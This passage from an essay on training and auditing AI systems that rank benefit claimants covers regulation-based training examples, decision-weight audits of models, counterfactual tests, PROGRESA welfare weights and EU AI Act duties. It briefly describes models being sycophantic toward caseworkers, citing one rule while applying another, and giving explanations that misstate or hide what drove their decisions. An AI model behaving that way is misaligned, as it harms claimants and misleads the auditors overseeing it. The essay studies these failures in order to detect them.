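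| Regulation A: lowest income first, no deductions | Ann, with £95 against £110 |
| Regulation B: lowest income after disability costs first | Ben, with £80 against £95 |
| Regulation C: the same as B, but deduct at most £10 | Ann, with £95 against £100 |
| Regulation D: bring as many people as possible to an income of £120, no deductions | Ben, who would reach £125, while Ann would reach £110 |
| Regulation E: lowest "available income" first, with no definition of the term | No ranking. The model gives the result under each meaning and passes the file to an official who may interpret the rule |
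| Regulation A, still in force while a court considers whether it must allow deductions | Ann, with a note that Ben would come first if the challenge succeeded |
| Regulation A, and a caseworker's comment that Ben deserves the money more | Ann |
| No regulation, and an adviser who asks what the rule should be | The main standards and what each implies for Ann and Ben |

Each regulation comes with its source, which every answer must cite. "Ann first" is the better answer under Regulation A and the worse one under Regulation B. If the training set contains equal numbers of examples under each, a model that ignores the regulation will be right only half the time and can improve only by reading it. Regulation C keeps the model from learning the shortcut of putting Ben first whenever a regulation mentions disability costs.

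The agency would also vary details that should not affect the answer, such as the order of the names or the caseworker's opinion. With 500 cases, Regulations A to D, three versions of the caseworker's comment and two orders of names, it would have 12,000 examples. An ordinary program could calculate the answers to all of these. Lawyers would have to write the answers for Regulation E and the pending court case, because a programmer who filled those gaps would be setting the standard.

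If an ordinary program can calculate the answers, it should probably also do the ranking when the system is in use. The language model would then read letters and receipts, work out which facts the rule requires and explain the result. It would still need the training, because deciding whether a taxi receipt counts as a disability cost can change the result as much as the ranking formula does.

### Likely failures

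People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training a model on their ratings can teach it to agree. Askell and colleagues say Claude should avoid being sycophantic. In a benefits office, a sycophantic model might find a reason to interpret the rule the way the caseworker prefers. Training it to adopt any perspective on request could make this worse. The training examples therefore have to distinguish a caseworker's evidence from the caseworker's preferences. For example, the model should use the new figure if the caseworker reports that Ben's taxi costs have risen to £40, but it should not change the ranking because the caseworker says the rule is unfair to Ben.

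**Naming a standard without applying it.** A model may cite Regulation B and still rank claimants by income alone. Suppose disability costs change who should come first in only 50 of 1,000 pairs of claimants. The model would rank 95 per cent of the pairs correctly, but in those 50 it would wrongly pass over the person with the higher disability costs. *Whose Alignment?* reports a similar problem in one of the areas it tested, where models that differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's decision process were similarly accurate. Developers can reduce the risk by training on many cases in which Regulation B and income alone give different rankings, even if such cases are rare in practice.

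A model's account of its standard is weak evidence that it applies that standard. When Huang and colleagues quoted principles from the public's constitution to the model trained on them, it tended to express agreement. This shows that the model had learned to endorse the principles, which is easier than acting on them.

A model trained to apply a supplied standard may apply an unlawful one. Suppose the regulations set an income limit of £120, but the software supplier's instructions set it at £110, perhaps because nobody updated them. A claimant has an income of £115. Under both developers' rules, the model will normally follow the supplier's instructions. Anthropic's exception for illegal instructions helps only if the model detects the conflict, and it may not have the current regulations. The agency should supply the law along with the instructions and include examples of conflicts between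 the two in the training set. In this case, the right answer is to recommend payment under the regulations and report the discrepancy to the department.

If every unlawful instruction in the training set is harsher than the law, the model may learn to treat harshness as a sign of illegality. The set should therefore also include unlawfully generous instructions, and £90 limits that Parliament has validly enacted and the model has to apply.

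## Auditing whether a system applies the standard it was given

Training a system to follow an agency's rule does not guarantee that it will, and its answers may not reveal the failure. It may recommend the right claimant for the wrong reason, or cite one regulation and apply another. Suppose a regulation gives priority to disabled claimants, but the system has learned to give priority to parents. If most disabled claimants in last year's files had children, its advice would usually have matched the regulation. The agency might not notice the error until a disabled claimant without children applied. An audit therefore has to examine how each fact affects the advice, as well as how often the advice is right.

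### Comparing decision weights

*Whose Alignment?*, by Niklas Weller and Emilio Barkett, adapts a method that psychologists have long used to study how doctors and other experts weigh evidence. It has five steps:

1. The auditor lists the facts that might matter and records them in the same form for every case.
2. The auditor fits a logistic regression to the institution's past decisions, which gives each fact a weight.
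3. The model decides the same cases, and the auditor fits the same kind of regression to its decisions.
4. The auditor compares the two sets of weights.
5. The auditor tells the model how the institution weighs the facts, has it decide the cases again and repeats the comparison.

A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …]))

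Each x is a fact, each w is its weight, and b sets how readily the decision-maker says yes overall. The facts must first be on a common scale so that the weights on age and income, for example, are comparable.

The comparison uses cosine similarity. If the institution's weights are u and the model's are v, it is

Σ(uₖ × vₖ) / (√Σuₖ² × √Σvₖ²)

The result is 1 if the two sets of weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Here is an invented example:

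| Fact | Office's weight | Model's weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income gap | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Disability | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Children | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The squares in each column of weights add up to 1, so the denominator is 1 and the similarity is 0.48. The office and the model both give weight to income, but they differ on what else counts. If two claimants have the same income gap, the office puts a disabled claimant without children ahead of a parent without a disability, and the model does the reverse.

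Cosine similarity compares only the proportions between the weights. Two offices with identical weights would therefore score 1 even if one approved 70 per cent of claims and the other 10 per cent, since the difference would be in b.

The weights also describe a model's behaviour, not the computation inside it, but they can be stable enough to measure. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted similar regressions to AI judges, which are models that assess other models' answers. Estimating a judge's weights from two halves of the data gave a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. An agency that replaces its model should therefore repeat the audit, even if the instructions stay the same.

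### Human rights judgments

Weller and Barkett first tried the method on 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini recorded 45 yes-or-no features of each case, on matters such as delay and access to a lawyer, and ten models then decided the cases.

Without guidance, the models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted it. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also reached the court's conclusion more often, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers then told each model which features were strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's past decisions. These are the results for five of the ten:

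| Model | Similarity without guidance | Similarity after learning the court's weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 |

Similarity rose for eight of the ten models, and the gains were statistically significant for the last three in the table. Showing a model how its weights differed from the court's and asking it to correct itself was less reliable. This helped Claude Haiku 4.5 even more than the plain description had, but it reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's similarity from 0.84 to about 0.50.

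GPT-5.4-mini had the highest score without guidance, but the design may have inflated that score. The same model had recorded the features of each case, so its reading of the facts was built into the measurement. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost the same without having recorded anything. The court's weights are also a rough estimate. The regression distinguished violations from non-violations with an AUC of only 0.71 (0.5 is chance), so much of the court's reasoning is missing from the comparison.

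### Consumer credit and a target nobody should copy

The second study used a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records with 20 facts about each applicant. Five models classified applicants as good or bad risks. The results below are for 600 cases, half of them recorded as good risks.

| Model | Share classified as good | Agreement with the record | Similarity without guidance | Similarity after learning the weights |
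|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0% | 48.3% | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 50.5% | 44.2% | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.5% | 48.8% | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2% | 53.5% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 5.5% | 52.5% | 0.03 | 0.12 |

GPT-5.4-mini gave good ratings about twelve times as often as DeepSeek, yet the two models' accuracy differed by only about four percentage points. Both were about as accurate as a system that rejected everybody, which would have been right half the time. A simple regression on the same facts was right 71.5 per cent of the time.

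Learning the weights helped much less here than with the court's decisions. When the researchers told Grok that it approved too few people, it overcorrected and classified 99.5 per cent of applicants as good.

A higher similarity would not have been a clear improvement, because the historical pattern was discriminatory. It gave a weight of 0.16 to sex and marital status and 0.13 to being a foreign worker, about as much as to housing or length of employment. A model with a similarity of 1 would have copied these weights, so matching a policy closely is a success only if the institution is entitled to apply that policy.

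When the models learned the weights, they relied more on legitimate facts. For example, the average weight on the applicant's current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The weight on foreign-worker status fell in four models and stayed the same in the fifth. The models may have been resisting discrimination, as well-trained models should. But they performed the task so poorly that they may have been unable to adopt the policy, and Weller and Barkett do not settle which explanation is right.

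The records may also not show a bank's decisions, although Weller and Barkett treat them that way. According to Ulrike Grömping's *South German Credit Data* (2019), which corrected errors in the data set, the good and bad labels record whether borrowers kept to their contracts. If so, the weights reflect who repaid, not how loan officers chose. Weller and Barkett's study still illustrates the danger of copying a historical pattern, but it is weaker evidence about whether models can follow an institution's policy.

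A benefits agency can avoid much of this difficulty by auditing the model against the regulation rather than past decisions, which contain caseworkers' mistakes and prejudices. An ordinary program can apply the regulation to every test case, and the auditor can compare the model's results with the program's.

Asking a model for its reasons can't replace testing its decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 described foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 per cent of credit cases, although the status had little effect on its decisions. The opposite mismatch would be worse for claimants, because a model that relied on nationality without mentioning it would pass any audit based only on its explanations.

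### Changing the standard

Fitted weights require hundreds of decisions and can miss rules that a weighted sum cannot express, such as a limit that applies only to people under 25. An auditor can look for such rules by changing one detail of a case and checking whether the advice changes.

The auditor first changes the standard and keeps the cases the same. For example, an audit might use 200 pairs of claimants and two regulations, one that ranks people by income and one that deducts disability costs from income before ranking them. The regulations put a different person first in 40 of the pairs. The auditor runs every pair under both regulations. A model that follows its instructions will change its advice in those 40 pairs and in none of the other 160.

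Suppose a model ranks every pair correctly by income. Under the second regulation, it changes its advice in only 10 of the 40 pairs where it should, and in 8 pairs where it should not. It has followed the change of law in only a quarter of the cases where the change mattered, even though its advice is still right in 162 of the 200 pairs, or 81 per cent.

Swapping the titles of the two regulations tests whether the model reads the text. A model that associates the second title with deducting disability costs will still deduct them when the text under that title forbids it. The auditor can also invent a rule, such as giving priority to whoever has gone longest without a payment. The model is unlikely to have seen this rule in training, so it has to read the rule to get the right answer.

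### Changing only the income

The next test finds the threshold that a system really uses. Suppose the income limit is £120 a week. The auditor writes one application and raises the income from £100 to £160 in steps of £1, leaving everything else the same. The highest income at which the system still recommends payment is its effective limit. The auditor then changes one other fact and repeats the test. The difference between the two effective limits shows, in pounds, how much that fact affects the system's recommendation.

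| Claimant | Correct limit | Limit the system uses | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special costs | £120 | £120 | The system applies the limit correctly |
| £30 of disability costs, which the law deducts in full | £150 | £138 | It deducts only £18 |
| No special costs, but a foreign-sounding name | £120 | £114 | The name costs the claimant £6 a week |

An ordinary accuracy check could easily miss the last two errors. The second affects only disabled claimants with incomes between £139 and £150, and the third affects only people with foreign-sounding names and incomes between £115 and £120. If few such people appear in the test files, the system will seem almost perfect.

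Trying every step takes 61 requests for each version. An auditor could find a single switching point in about six requests by repeatedly halving the range, but would miss a system that switches more than once, perhaps because it mixes the current limit with an old one.

A similar test can show which standard a model applies when nobody gives it a limit. The auditor asks it to divide £100 between one person whose income stays at £80 and another whose income rises with each request. If the second person's share declines smoothly, the model's behaviour resembles the priority view. A sudden drop at one income would suggest that the model treats that income as enough.

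### Repeating the same case

A system can use the right limit on average and still treat identical claimants differently. If it approves a particular case 90 per cent of the time, nearly one in five pairs of identical claimants will get different results.

A few repetitions prove little. If a model gives the same answer n times in a row, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the share of different answers is below

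1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 26 per cent for 10 repetitions, 3 per cent for 100 and 1 per cent for 300. In a programme that decides a million claims a year, even 1 per cent could mean 10,000 results that depend on chance.

Submitting the same text again is also too easy a test, because developers can configure many models to give nearly the same answer to the same input. The auditor should also vary details that should not matter, such as the order of the claimants or the wording of a letter. The most useful cases to repeat are those close to the limit or dependent on unclear documents. A system should fail if its rankings are inconsistent, as those of small models were for homeless households in St Louis. It needs more than consistency to pass, since it may wrongly refuse Ben every time.

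### Inferring what a programme values

All these tests compare a system with a written standard. Many programmes instead rank people by a score, and nobody has stated the values behind it. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) presents a way to infer those values from who gets help.

A programme might put a household first because that household gains more from the payment, or because the programme gives more weight to that household's gains. Suppose one household would gain 30 and another 10. If the programme pays the first, it may weight both households' gains equally, but if it pays the second, it must give each unit of that household's gain at least three times the weight it gives the first's.

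In a simplified form of their model, the value of treating household i is

wᵢ × (b₁ × Δ₁ᵢ + b₂ × Δ₂ᵢ + … + a)

Each Δ is the programme's effect on one outcome, such as consumption or health, and each b is the importance of that outcome. The term a is the value of giving the payment regardless of its effects, and wᵢ is the household's welfare weight. The researchers first estimate the effects, then find the weights that best explain the ranking.

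They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of about $20 a month if their children attended school or had regular medical check-ups. The government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998, while the rest waited until 2000. This allowed the researchers to estimate how much each kind of household gained, and they used these estimates to analyse the ranking of 7,767 households. They also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 about who should have priority.

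In the table, a positive number means higher priority or a higher welfare weight. The figures are logarithms, so 0.10 is roughly 10 per cent.

| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied welfare weight, 1999 | Implied welfare weight, 2003 | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Higher income (per log unit) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
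| Each additional member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

Indigenous households ranked much higher than others, but they also gained much more from the money, enough to explain their ranking without any favouritism. If anything, the 1999 score implicitly gave their gains slightly less weight than other people's. After the government revised the score in 2003, it implicitly gave their gains slightly more weight, close to what residents said they wanted.

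The result for indigenous households depends on how the researchers measured gains. The table measures consumption gains proportionally, so a 10 per cent rise counts the same at any level of consumption. When Björkegren and colleagues measured gains in pesos, the 1999 weight for indigenous households was positive, though much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. An auditor who reported only one version could make the programme look biased in either direction.

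PROGRESA's official aims included better health and education for poor children, but these accounted for less than 1 per cent of the value implied by the ranking. Consumption accounted for about 45 per cent, and giving the payment itself for about 55. This suggests that the score was poorly designed to find the households whose children would benefit most, although the estimates for health and schooling are too imprecise to prove that the programme neglected children. According to the researchers, a programme aimed only at raising school attendance would have given priority to richer households.

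These weights show which values are consistent with a ranking, but they don't show what anyone intended. PROGRESA's designers built the score to predict which households were poor, before they knew how much each would gain. The method also needs at least one characteristic that affects how much households gain but that the programme does not value for its own sake. The researchers used several, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in the household. If the programme did value these characteristics, perhaps as signs of hardship, the estimates could be wrong.

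An agency could use the same method on an AI system's proposed ranking before paying anyone, if it had good estimates of who gains. Most agencies lack these estimates and would need to run a trial first.

### Wrongful exclusions and appeals

An audit of outcomes starts by estimating how many of the people a system refused should have qualified. Appeals provide some evidence, but only about people who appeal. If an agency refuses 10,000 applications, 400 people appeal and 300 of them win, then at least 3 per cent of the refusals were wrong. The true figure could be far higher, because many people do not know they can appeal or cannot wait for the result.

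A random sample gives a much better estimate. Officials who have not seen the system's recommendations decide 500 refused applications again. If they find 60 that should have succeeded, the error rate is 12 per cent, give or take about three points. That suggests around 1,200 wrongful refusals, of which appeals corrected only 300.

A low success rate on appeal can mean that the original decisions were good or that the appeals process was bad. In South Africa, for example, a rule barred applicants for the R370 grant from submitting new evidence on appeal. The officials who re-decide the sample therefore need to look at payslips and other original documents. If they consult the same faulty database, they will confirm its mistakes.

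Even this audit misses people who never applied, and it inherits the official definition of an error.

The agency could do this work most easily, since it already holds the files, but both it and the company that sold the system have an interest in a good result. An independent auditor can find what both have missed, as Michigan's state auditor did with the MiDAS fraud findings. Outside researchers could also run most of the tests described here without seeing a model's inner workings, but they would need permission to submit test cases or access to past decisions.

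An auditor testing for discrimination may need to know claimants' ethnicity or health, which privacy law protects. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, now allows developers and the organisations that use their systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including anonymised or artificial data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This permission does not oblige a benefits agency to look for bias.

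### What the EU AI Act requires

That regulation amends the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, in force since 2024. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the law, these include systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. These systems are classed as high-risk because claimants typically depend on the benefits and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities, according to *Recital 58*.

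The European Commission excludes some tools used in benefits offices, including systems that only decide which official should assess an application and systems that use anonymised data to suggest suitable support services. A tool that selects existing claims for review is harder to classify. If it only distributes files, it resembles the first exclusion. But the European Commission's *Essential Services* covers systems that determine whether people are legitimately entitled to what they receive, and scoring how likely a claim is to be wrong comes close to that.

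Before a public body first uses a high-risk system of this kind, it has to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must contain:

- how the agency will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
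- what the agency will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The agency must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems, and update the assessment when circumstances change. Since July, it has been able to refer to or reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

The list would make an agency think about who might lose benefits and how they could object. But it does not explicitly require the agency to state which currency and threshold the system applies, or to test whether the system follows them. An agency could complete all six items for a system that deducts only £18 of Ben's £30.

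Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were not ready.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Measures to improve staff's understanding of AI | In force since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
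| Permission to use sensitive data to check for bias | In force since July 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk benefits systems, including the impact assessment | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for public authorities' systems already in use by then | Due by 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |

The rule in the last row gives agencies an incentive to start systems early. A system that starts in November 2027 can run for more than two and a half years before it has to comply, while one that starts a month later has to comply at once.

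Supervision is also incomplete. Member states should have appointed their authorities by August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summer 2026 overview, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a few countries, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had notified the Commission of their contact points. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft.

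Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request the documents that supervisors hold under the Act. The supervisor must obtain them from the developer or the agency if necessary. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights have been violated, the rights body can ask the supervisor to organise a test of the system. A claimants' group that suspects discrimination may have a better chance of persuading such a body to investigate than of getting access to the system.

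### The justice of the standard

A system could pass all of these tests and still leave people without enough to eat. In South Africa, an audit would count Johan's refusal as correct, even though he cannot afford an adequate diet.

Citizens can use inferred welfare weights to see what a programme's ranking implies and object to it. But comparing those weights with public opinion cannot settle whether the ranking is fair. Even if PROGRESA's weights had exactly matched the answers of the 429 residents, those residents could all have been wrong about what they owed to indigenous families.
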